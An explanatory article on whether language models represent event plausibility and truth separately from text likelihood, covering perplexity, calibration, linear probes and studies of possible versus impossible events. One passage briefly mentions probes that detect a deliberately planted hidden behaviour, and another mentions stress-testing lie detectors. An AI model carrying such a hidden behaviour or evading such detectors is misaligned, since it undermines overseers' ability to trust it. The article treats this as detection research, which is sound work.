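# Whether language models track plausibility and truth separately from the likelihood of text

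## Likelihood, plausibility, truth and confidence in a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Probable text is often true because much of what people write is accurate, but popular misconceptions are also probable, and an obscure fact can be improbable.

Since about 2022, researchers have looked inside language models for signals of whether the event in a sentence could happen, whether a statement is true, and whether the model's own answer is right. They disagree about how much these signals differ from the probability the model assigns to the text. A signal that differed from this probability and marked falsehoods as the model wrote them would let developers catch errors that are hard to notice in fluent text.

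### From a context to the probability of a string

Most current language models are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network updates each vector separately. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. By the last layer, the vector for "in" must contain all the information relevant to the next word, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone.

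From this vector the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities, as Calvin's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* explains, by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

$$P(v \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a tiny one. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again. Training on raw text adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that came next in the text becomes slightly more probable. Developers then train chat models further on human ratings of answers, so their probabilities reflect what raters liked as well as what people wrote.

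To get from one token to a whole string, multiply. The chain rule of probability, as Vassar's *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025) notes, lets the next-token probabilities combine into the probability of any sequence. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log P(u_1,\dots,u_N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})$$

This is the likelihood of the string. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, use exactly this sum as the probability of a sentence. It has an awkward property: every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one, so long sentences score lower than short ones whatever they are about. Averaging over tokens removes most of the problem, and perplexity is that average turned back into an ordinary number. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, give the usual formula:

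$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the tokens "using", "some" and "ice" after "She chilled the drink". The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.079. They sum to −4.159 and average −1.386, so the perplexity is $e^{1.386} = 4$. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If "snow" replaces "ice" and has a probability of 0.001, the sum drops to −8.987 and the perplexity rises to 20.

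High perplexity therefore means that a text is unexpected given the model's predictions, largely because it is unfamiliar. Haller and colleagues checked this on OLMo, a family of models with public training data, and found that a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occurred in that data.

### Three things that likelihood is not

Plausibility is how readily an event could happen in the world, regardless of how it is worded. It comes in degrees, and *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) relates it to how likely an event is to occur in the world rather than in text. These likelihoods differ partly because of reporting bias, in which people write about remarkable events and leave out routine ones. An event can also be plausible even if no text has ever recorded it, which *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract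 Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) includes in its definition of plausibility.

Lepori and colleagues sort events into four categories. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, and chilling it with snow is improbable but possible. Chilling it with fire is impossible because it breaks a law of nature, and chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable because a day is not the kind of thing that could chill a drink in any world.

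None of this depends on vocabulary, whereas likelihood does. "The farrier slaked his thirst with tepid oolong" is an unlikely string about a man drinking tea. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain such cases by writing the probability of a string $s$ as a sum over the messages $m$ that it might express and over whether the speaker follows the grammar ($g = 1$) or slips ($g = 0$):

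$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

A language model should assign a higher likelihood to "He went to the store" than to "Cordelia went to the store", because people talk about some man more often than about a Cordelia, even though the two trips are equally ordinary. A sentence's content can even affect its likelihood more than its grammar does. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, assigned a higher likelihood to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because English speakers seldom discuss more than one moon. A difference in likelihood between two sentences can thus reflect names, topic, length and grammar all at once, so researchers in this field rely heavily on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one respect.

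A factual statement is true if it describes what is actually the case. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) applies the term only to declarative statements and distinguishes truth from sincerity and obedience. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model writes "Paris is in Egypt", the model has obeyed, but the statement is false. The paper also gives the standard example of a false statement that is likely as text. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B ranks "France" as the most probable country, although it makes the sentence false. "Mongolia" would make the sentence true but is less probable. Across the paper's negated sentences about cities, the more probable statements tend to be false.

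Plausibility also differs from truth. The sentence "Jane Austen married a clergyman" is plausible but false. The American park ranger Roy Sullivan did survive seven lightning strikes, though hardly anyone would have called that plausible beforehand.

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. A model may state it in words ("I am 80 percent sure"), or researchers may compute it, for instance from P(True), the probability the model gives to the word "True" when a prompt asks whether an answer is correct. The likelihood of the answer's text may not match confidence, because one answer can be worded in many ways. Asked where New Orleans is, a model might divide its probability among "Louisiana", "in Louisiana" and "the southern United States", giving none of them more than one half even though all are correct. Confidence also differs from truth, since a model can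 be 95 percent confident in a wrong answer.

Confidence is useful when it is calibrated, meaning that answers given 70 percent turn out right 70 percent of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts $n$ answers into $B$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

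A model might answer 100 questions, 60 with 90 percent confidence and 40 with 60 percent confidence. If it gets 75 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second right, its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing calibration with claims that no model could have learned, such as "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even." Confidence far from 50 percent in that claim is a mistake whatever the real count.

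### Reading a model's internal vectors

Likelihood comes out of the last layer. The search for other signals mostly looks earlier, in the residual stream, which is the vector that a transformer holds at each token position and updates layer by layer. A layer adds to this vector and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a rescaling step, as

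$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where Attn is the attention step, MLP is the small neural network, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. Halfway up the stack, then, the vector at the end of a sentence is a running total of everything that the layers have written there so far. Some of it will shape the next token. Some may matter only for later tokens, or for none.

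A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on such vectors. For a truth probe, they run labelled true and false statements through the model, save the vector at the final token of each, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself does not change. If the probe also works on new statements, $w$ is a candidate truth direction: moving along it in the space of vectors takes one from typical false statements towards typical true ones.

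Most studies score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Suppose two true statements get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.1. Three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) explains that a value of 0 means the ranking is completely inverted, which is a different kind of failure from guessing.

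AUROC depends only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers, so a model can do well on calibration and poorly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that assigns 70 percent confidence to every answer and is right 70 percent of the time has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### What would show a separate signal

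"The model tracks truth separately from likelihood" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in strength:

1. Readability: a probe can recover the property from the model's internal vectors.
2. Independence: the reading survives when researchers hold likelihood fixed or reverse its usual relation to the property.
3. Use: the model draws on the signal in producing its output.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that probes extract a significant amount of information even from randomized versions of a network. Part of the problem is that the probe may memorize its training examples. The standard check is a control task, in which researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. This difference tends to be large for linear probes but often not for more flexible ones, which is one reason most work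 on truth uses linear probes.

A control task does not guard against confounders, which are features that accompany the target in the training data. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to detect grammatical category but may only be recognizing particular words, since most words usually belong to one category. The problem is worse for truth because researchers need settled, unambiguous statements to train on. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that on such statements, truth coincides with being easy to verify online or with being what most Westerners believe. In earlier work, they tested probes trained on statements without negations. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once sentences with "not" were included, so the probes had not learned truth in general.

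Likelihood is the confounder that matters most here. In a set of sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", the true ones are usually also the expected ones, so a probe can score well just by detecting predictable endings. The standard of independence addresses this problem, and one way to meet it is through the choice of sentences. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tests whether a probe for grammaticality is actually detecting probability by comparing probes trained on different selections of sentences. One selection pairs improbable grammatical sentences with probable ungrammatical ones. Another exaggerates the usual tendency for grammatical sentences to be more probable, and a baseline ignores probability. A probe that detects only probability should drop to chance on held-out sentences after training on the first selection.

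Another way is to change the context. Von Klinski and colleagues show a model a series of questions with wrong answers, under a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, until the next wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. Then a probe that follows truth keeps an AUROC near 1, while one that follows likelihood falls towards 0. A third way is to adjust the probe scores statistically. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) removes from each score whatever the log-probability, token count and letter of the answer option can predict, and tests what remains. This adjustment is only as good as its regression, so reversing the likelihoods usually gives more convincing evidence. Neither method rules out unmeasured confounders.

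Use is a causal claim, and testing it takes an intervention: researchers change the internal vectors during a run and see whether the output changes as predicted. They can delete the probe's direction from the vector,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

and check whether the model's answers suffer. They can also transplant. Marks and Tegmark save the vectors from a run on a true statement about Toronto, insert them one at a time into a run on a false statement about Chicago, and watch whether "TRUE" gains on "FALSE" as the model's verdict. A null result from deletion settles little, as Barez and colleagues warn, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

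Information that a probe can read from a model may have no effect on the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in a vision model that counts objects, where a probe could accurately read the count from final-layer vectors that no longer affected the prediction. The paper also reports middle-layer vectors that did affect the prediction, even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

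Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the direction used by a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized Google model, into many smaller features. They ranked the features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False answer responded to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists. Deleting shared features flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting an equal number of features that ranked high only in the probe flipped it on 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped it on 1 percent. So part of the probe's direction affects the model's answer, but most of the features the probe weights heavily are not among those the answer is most sensitive to.

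Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a compatible result in three models from different developers. The direction that best detected truthfulness was never the one that best changed the model's behaviour. A good detector tilts away from directions in which statements vary for reasons unrelated to truth, which improves detection but doesn't help change behaviour. If intervening with a probe's direction has little effect, that is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores truth, since a nearby direction might have worked.

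How many of these tests a signal has to pass depends on its purpose. A claim about how the model works requires showing that the model uses the signal, but an alarm can work without this. Barez and colleagues describe simple linear probes that detected a deliberately planted hidden behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, and for that purpose it did not matter whether the model relied on the direction. Even an alarm needs to be independent of likelihood, though, because one that tracks only likelihood will miss the fluent, expected falsehoods that its users most need to catch.

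## How well the probability of a sentence measures the plausibility of an event

A simple way to test whether a language model tracks which of two events is more plausible is to compare the likelihoods it assigns to sentences describing them. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* describes probabilities learned from text as the state-of-the-art approximation of event plausibility. The method needs no labelled data or prompt. It works very well on some pairs of sentences but ranks the less plausible event higher on others, mostly because likelihood also depends on things other than plausibility.

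### What goes into the probability of a sentence

In the formula of Hu and colleagues, the probability of a string depends on its message and on whether the writer makes a grammatical slip. Slips are rare, which simplifies the formula a good deal. For a grammatical sentence $s$ with message $m$, and an ungrammatical sentence $s'$ that is one slip away from it,

$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + c$$

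where $\epsilon$ is the small probability of a slip and $c$ is roughly constant. Subtracting one from the other removes the message and leaves the cost of the error. This is the justification for testing a model's grammar with minimal pairs.

Testing plausibility requires the opposite kind of pair, in which the wording stays the same and the event changes. Hu and colleagues treat two wordings of one event as two different messages, which keeps their mathematics simple but hides the distinction that matters here. Splitting the message into an event $e$ and a wording $w$ gives

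$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(e) + \log P(w \mid e)$$

The first term reflects how often people write about such an event, and the second how often they would put it in those words. Only the first has anything to do with plausibility. Some invented numbers show how the second can get in the way:

| Sentence | Event | Wording | Sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nanny tutored the boy | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |
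| The boy tutored the nanny | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| The governess instructed the lad | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |
| The lad instructed the governess | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

Within each pair, the plausible sentence is 100 times more probable than the implausible one, which is exactly the ratio between the probabilities of the events. The rare words don't change this ratio, because they make both sentences in the second pair less probable by the same factor. But they distort comparisons across pairs, so "The boy tutored the nanny" is ten times more probable than "The governess instructed the lad", although it describes the rarer event. Comparing sentences within pairs would therefore get every answer right, while ranking all four together would give an AUROC of 0.75.

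Hu and colleagues found the same contrast for grammar in GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B. Both models gave the grammatical sentence a higher likelihood in about 80 percent of minimal pairs, but when the researchers pooled the sentences, the AUROC for separating grammatical from ungrammatical ones never exceeded 0.75. Correcting for sentence length and word frequency helped only somewhat.

Critics reply that if likelihood measured grammar, no pairing would be necessary. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compared sentences by surprisal, the negative logarithm of probability. Semantically odd sentences had even higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones. This is a problem for measuring grammar. It is more encouraging for measuring plausibility, since odd meanings evidently lower a sentence's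 probability a lot, but we still can't tell from high surprisal alone whether a sentence is odd or ungrammatical.

Reporting bias distorts the event term itself, so matching the words does not remove it. If boys tutor their nannies a thousand times less often than the reverse, but writers are ten times more likely to mention it when it happens, the ratio is 1,000 in the world but only 100 in text. Fiction and figures of speech add to the problem. The word "dragon" is very probable after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", even though dragons do not exist.

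Synonyms also distort the measure because they divide an event's probability among several sentences. Suppose writers have four equally common ways to describe a plausible event and only one way to describe an implausible event. Each description of the plausible event then gets a quarter of that event's probability, so the plausible event has to appear in text more than four times as often as the implausible one before any one of its descriptions is more probable than the description of the implausible event.

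### Impossible events and merely unlikely ones

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, ran the test on five models, from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023). In their main set of sentence pairs, the second sentence swaps the two participants in an event, so both sentences contain the same words. In 128 pairs, one participant is a person and the other a thing, and the swap usually produces something impossible, as when "The teacher bought the laptop" becomes "The laptop bought the teacher". In another 129 pairs, both are people or animals, and the swap produces something unlikely, such as the boy tutoring the nanny. A model scores a point when it gives the plausible version the higher likelihood. For comparison, the researchers collected plausibility ratings on a seven-point scale.

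The models scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the impossible events, while people scored 1. On the unlikely events, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.84, while people scored 0.95. The perfect human score is slightly inflated because the researchers excluded raters whose ratings of the possible and impossible sentences differed by less than one point. But this doesn't explain why the models did so much worse on unlikely events.

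Part of the explanation may be that some of the unlikely pairs are hard even for people, such as whether an orderly is more likely to assist a dentist or a dentist an orderly. But the models also missed pairs that are easy for people. Only one of the five gave "The lion chased the tour-guide" a higher likelihood than the reverse. The models also scored below people on two further sets of sentences. In one, the unlikely version replaces the object ("The actor won the battle" for "The actor won the award"), and the models scored 0.86 to 0.93 while people scored 0.99. In the other, a set of 38 swaps such as a criminal arresting a cop, the models scored 0.79 to 0.89 while people scored 1.

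Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias contributes to the gap. Texts describe unlikely events more often than they happen, which brings their likelihoods close to those of ordinary events, but texts almost never describe impossible events such as a laptop buying a teacher. They did not test this explanation directly. They also discuss another explanation, which is that a laptop as buyer breaks a rule about the verb, because "buy" needs a living agent. A model can learn this rule from the words that appear with "buy", without knowing much about what buying involves. Impossible events that break no such rule, such as a woman giving birth to her own mother, would be a better test of knowledge about the world.

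Likelihood tracks plausibility much less well when sentences are compared outside their pairs. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, human ratings of possible and impossible sentences differed by 0.78 on average, while the models' likelihoods differed by 0.19. For likely and unlikely events, the differences were 0.38 and 0.06. The likelihoods of a sentence and its swapped version were also positively correlated (0.57 to 0.95), as expected if the shared words account for most of the score. Human ratings of the two versions were not positively correlated.

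The researchers also measured how much wording matters when the event barely changes. Across pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer", human ratings correlated at 0.90, while the models' likelihoods correlated at no more than 0.56. The likelihoods were much more consistent between active and passive versions of the same sentence, with correlations of at least 0.79.

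### Asking the model instead

Because wording affects a sentence's probability, researchers might instead ask the model directly which event is more plausible. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared sentence probabilities with direct questions on three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. They tested each model after its initial training on raw text and again after instruction tuning, which teaches it to follow requests. One prompt asked which of two sentences was more plausible, another asked for a rating from 1 to 7, and two asked for a yes or no about a single sentence.

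Likelihood gave consistent results, scoring 0.93 to 0.97 on the impossible events and 0.71 to 0.82 on the unlikely ones, much as in the earlier study. Prompting was less reliable. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on every prompt, although their likelihoods showed that they had learned a good deal about the same events. A prompted model also has to interpret the question and answer in the required form, and small models may fail at either step.

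The one clear exception was the instruction-tuned Mistral, which on the unlikely events scored 0.84 when prompted to choose between two sentences and 0.73 by likelihood. Instruction tuning had lowered the likelihood score from 0.82 and raised the prompted score from 0.63. With one of the yes-or-no prompts, though, the same tuned model scored 0.50. The finding that likelihood beats prompting therefore applies to small models and simple prompts, and may not hold for larger models. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) reports that prompting works only on sufficiently large models, but can then be more robust than likelihood for sentences unlike the model's usual style. That paper tested sentences whose meaning depends on which word carries the emphasis, so it does not establish whether the same is true for events.

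A second experiment in the 2024 study by Kauf and colleagues also showed that the probability of the word that makes a sentence odd tracks plausibility better than the probability of the whole sentence. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is odd by itself but sensible after a sentence about a girl who dressed up as a canary for Halloween. The models gave the key word, here "beak", a higher probability in the sensible case than in the odd one in 90 to 99 percent of items. For the whole sentence, they did so in only 76 to 84 percent. Once the odd word has appeared, the models adapt to it, and the words that follow can even become more probable than in the sensible case. Summing over the sentence therefore weakens the signal from the odd word, so checking each word as it appears is a better way to detect implausible statements.

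### When possibility and topic pull apart

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 beginnings of event descriptions, such as "baking a cake inside", and gave each a probable ending ("an oven"), an improbable one ("an airfryer"), an impossible one ("a freezer") and an inconceivable one ("a sigh"). They measured the average surprisal per token of only the ending, which determines the event, in GPT-2 models of three sizes and in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. In every model, the average was lowest for probable endings and rose through improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones.

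Word counts don't explain this, because the inconceivable endings were the most common in text, which should have made them more probable. A model that only counts word sequences in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens could not reliably separate the four kinds of event. The neural models must have generalized from the sequences in their training data, since many of these events would rarely or never have appeared there.

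Despite these results, surprisal doesn't measure how likely people think an event is. When people rated likelihood from 0 to 100, probable events averaged 92, improbable ones 46, impossible ones 5 and inconceivable ones 4. The difference between the last two was too small to distinguish from chance, but the models gave inconceivable endings clearly higher surprisal than impossible ones. People can usually tell impossible events from inconceivable ones too, but they don't treat the distinction as a difference in likelihood.

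In most of these comparisons, the more plausible event also has the more expected words, such as "oven" in a sentence about cake. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tried to separate possibility from two properties that usually accompany it, typicality (how usual the event is) and relatedness (how closely a word fits the topic of the sentence). One of their sentences begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". A doctor is typical and related. A patient is related but not typical, and a guest is neither, though both could discover a cure. Medication and a stamp could not, although medication is related to the topic.

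The researchers tested dozens of models with up to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. They used 154 English pairs for each comparison. The table shows the lowest and highest scores of any model. A score of 50 percent is chance.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Pairs in which the possible ending was more probable |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 96–100% |
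| doctor | medication | 86–98% |
| patient | stamp | 87–99% |
| patient | medication | 69–79% |
| guest | stamp | 68–85% |
| guest | medication | 17–43% |

In the last row, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher likelihood in most of the pairs. In another example, the models tend to assign a higher probability to a sentence saying that a car "was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to one saying it was given the ticket by the explorer. On a Mandarin version with 57 pairs, the models scored between 22 and 50 percent, so the best model performed at chance.

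In the rows for patient against medication and guest against stamp, relatedness is about equal on both sides, and all the models scored well above chance. So their likelihoods do reflect the fact that medication and stamps can't discover things, but the effect is weak enough that the topic can override it. In a regression on the individual pairs, Michaelov and colleagues found separate effects of relatedness, typicality and word frequency, and they name frequency as a confounder for future work to address.

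Larger models did no better on the hardest pairs. Gemma 2 scored 17 to 18 percent, below the 40 to 41 percent of the first Gemma models. The Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were saved throughout training, generally improved on the other comparisons as they trained, and the largest finished with the best scores. On guest against medication, no size rose above chance, and the larger models if anything got worse. With more training, models seem to learn which words belong together at least as fast as they learn what can happen.

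### What the favourable and unfavourable results have in common

These studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they compared different kinds of sentence pairs. Kauf's swapped sentences contain the same words, so the effects of topic and word frequency largely cancel, and the remaining difference in probability mostly reflects the plausibility of the event. Hu, Sosa and Ullman changed the words, but their improbable endings tend to stay on topic, such as snow for chilling a drink or detergent for washing hair. Michaelov and colleagues used an off-topic word for the possible event and an on-topic word for the impossible one, so the wording favored the impossible event.

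The one real disagreement left is over whether models can tell likely events from unlikely but possible ones. The models Kauf tested often confused the two, while those Hu, Sosa and Ullman tested separated them clearly. Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggest that the kind of event matters. Their items concern physical facts, whereas Kauf's concern social roles, and it is easier to imagine a boy tutoring his nanny than someone chilling a drink with snow. The scoring method probably matters too. Averages over 70 items can be in the right order even if a fair number of individual items are not, whereas Kauf's score counts every failure.

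Likelihood alone is therefore a good guide to which of two closely matched sentences describes a possible event, and a fair guide to which describes the likelier one. It is a poor guide to whether a single sentence is plausible, which is what an error alarm would need to detect. A model has no matched sentence for comparison as it writes, though it could generate alternatives and compare them, which works for some kinds of answer. Its mistakes are also likely to be on topic, like the medication that discovers a cure, and likelihood gives the least warning of these. Kauf and colleagues also found that a linear probe could read plausibility from the models' internal vectors, so the information may exist in a cleaner form before the model turns it into word probabilities.

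All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) included a newer one, Qwen3-30B, a multilingual model from 2025. It used Turkish sentences with two readings, like "The bodyguard of the model, who ran away from reporters, was very strong". Either person could have run away, but fashion models have more reason to. The 86 native speakers chose the first noun in the English translation (here the bodyguard) 65 percent of the time when world knowledge favoured that reading and 26 percent when it favoured the other. For the language models, Karakaş compared the likelihoods of two continuations, one for each reading. Qwen3 favoured the first noun in 70 percent of cases when it was the plausible choice and in 90 percent when it was not.

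That shift is in the wrong direction, but it is based on 20 sentences, and the difference in choices was not statistically significant. The task also requires more than the others, since the model has to use plausibility to decide who did what. A more direct check would be to run the guest and medication pairs on the largest current models with public weights. Companies have restricted access to the log-probabilities of many newer models, so outsiders may have to ask those models how plausible a sentence is.

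## Internal directions that separate possible from impossible events

Lepori and colleagues tested whether a model's internal vectors represent plausibility more cleanly than likelihood does. They looked for directions in the residual stream that separate probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified pairs of sentences at least as well as likelihood did, even on pairs where the wrong sentence tends to have the higher likelihood. This is good evidence of a separate signal for inconceivable events, but weaker evidence for the finer distinction between improbable and impossible ones.

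### Building a direction from pairs of sentences

The four categories are probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and inconceivable (with yesterday). Philosophers call such categories modal because they concern what could or could not be the case.

Lepori and colleagues built their directions from pairs of Hu, Sosa and Ullman's sentences, such as "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer" and "Someone baked a cake inside a sigh". Hu, Sosa and Ullman estimate that sentences of all four kinds appear about equally often in text, so a model could not easily tell them apart by their frequency in its training data.

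To find the direction for probable against impossible events, the researchers ran both sentences of each pair through the model separately. They saved the vector at the final full stop, at one chosen layer, and subtracted the impossible sentence's vector $r_i^-$ from the probable sentence's vector $r_i^+$. The average of these differences over all $n$ pairs is the modal difference vector:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^+ - r_i^-\right)$$

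The full stop is a sensible place to look because attention can have brought in information from every word by then. Both sentences also have the same token there, so the difference cannot simply come from the token itself.

Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers. In one pair of sentences, the probable sentence has the vector (3, 1) and the impossible one has (1, 2). In another pair, the vectors are (4, 0) and (2, −1). Subtracting the impossible sentence's vector from the probable one's gives (2, −1) for the first pair and (2, 1) for the second, which average to (2, 0). The differences in the second number arose for reasons peculiar to each pair, so they cancelled out.

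To classify a new pair, the researchers project both sentences onto $\bar{v}$, which means multiplying the numbers in each sentence's vector by the matching numbers in $\bar{v}$ and adding the results. If the sentence vectors are (5, 3) and (4, 9), the projections are 10 and 8, and the method labels the first sentence as the probable one. The method needs no threshold because it compares the two projections with each other, so it cannot classify a single sentence.

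There are six ways to pair the four categories, and each has its own vector. The researchers chose the layer for each by cross-validation, repeatedly building the vector from four fifths of the pairs and testing it on the rest. They compared the results with three baselines:

- The sum of the log-probabilities of a sentence's tokens, with the more plausible sentence expected to score higher.
- The first three principal components of the model's vectors for ordinary Wikipedia text, which are the directions along which those vectors vary most.
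- Random directions.

The last two went through the same search for the best layer, so they show how much of a good score could come from searching many layers until some direction happens to work.

### Tests on sentences where likelihood misleads

The vectors were tested on three other sets of sentences without refitting. One set includes events that are impossible for biological reasons, such as being born with two wings, whereas the impossible events in the sentences used to fit the vectors break the laws of physics.

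Another set has pairs like "The scientific research was funded by the traveler" and the same sentence ending in "microscope". A microscope fits the topic but cannot fund anything. Michaelov and colleagues found that using likelihood to distinguish such pairs could be less accurate than chance. The last set contains Kauf's swapped sentences, such as one in which a laptop buys a teacher. Lepori and colleagues classify both the microscope and laptop sentences as inconceivable because "fund" and "buy" require a living agent; other researchers call them impossible.

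Researchers tested 11 models, five of which have at least 2 billion parameters. On average across those five, the vectors separated every pair of categories in the test sets at least as well as likelihood did, and sometimes much better. Improbable and impossible events are the hardest to separate, and Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports roughly 85 percent accuracy on that pair.

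Only the modal difference vectors were reliable on both of the harder sets. On the microscope pairs, choosing by likelihood systematically gave the wrong sentence, while the modal difference vectors and the principal components did well. On the swapped pairs, the modal difference vectors and likelihood did best. A direction that measured only likelihood should have failed on the microscope pairs too.

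However, that argument covers only inconceivable events. Only one test set contains impossible events in the narrower sense, and none of its pairs were designed to make the impossible sentence more probable. A vector that partly measured likelihood could therefore still do well at separating improbable from impossible events. The vector for separating impossible from inconceivable events had no outside test, because none of the three sets contains both categories.

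Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters did worse on every comparison. In these models, likelihood separated probable from inconceivable events better than the vectors did. This suggests that the models have no single direction covering both kinds of inconceivable event (baking something inside a sigh, and a laptop buying something). Four of the six smaller models belong to the GPT-2 family, released in 2019, so their age and training data may matter as well as their size.

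### Which distinctions appear first

Lepori and colleagues also looked at when each distinction becomes readable, using only the source sentences. Inconceivable events became distinguishable from the rest first, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. The order was the same from smaller to larger models, from earlier to later layers, and over the training of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published copies saved during training. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

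Hu, Sosa and Ullman found the same order over training in surprisal, so the order alone does not show that the internal signal is separate. The two measures differ more clearly in how they change with model size. The internal distinctions were sharper in larger models, while surprisal changed little. The two studies tested different models, but the contrast fits the finding that larger models did no better by likelihood on the hardest pairs.

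### Agreement with human judgments

People don't always agree with the researchers' labels, and their disagreements allow a finer test. Lepori and colleagues projected each sentence onto three vectors: probable against improbable, improbable against impossible, and impossible against inconceivable. They then trained a small statistical model to predict from these projections what share of people would choose each category. They tested it on each sentence in turn after training it on all the others. They repeated this with likelihood and the other baselines.

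The modal difference vectors generally gave the best predictions, including of how divided people were. For some of the paper's examples, the table shows the share of people who called each event possible and the predictions of that share computed from Gemma-2-9B.

| Someone is about to… | People | From the vectors | From likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
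| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The prediction from likelihood is nearly the same for five hours and five years, although almost everyone thinks the first is possible and the second is impossible. The vectors correctly order the durations as five hours, five days and five years. Brown University gives "Someone cleaned the floor with a hat" as another sentence people may disagree about, with some calling it impossible and others just unlikely.

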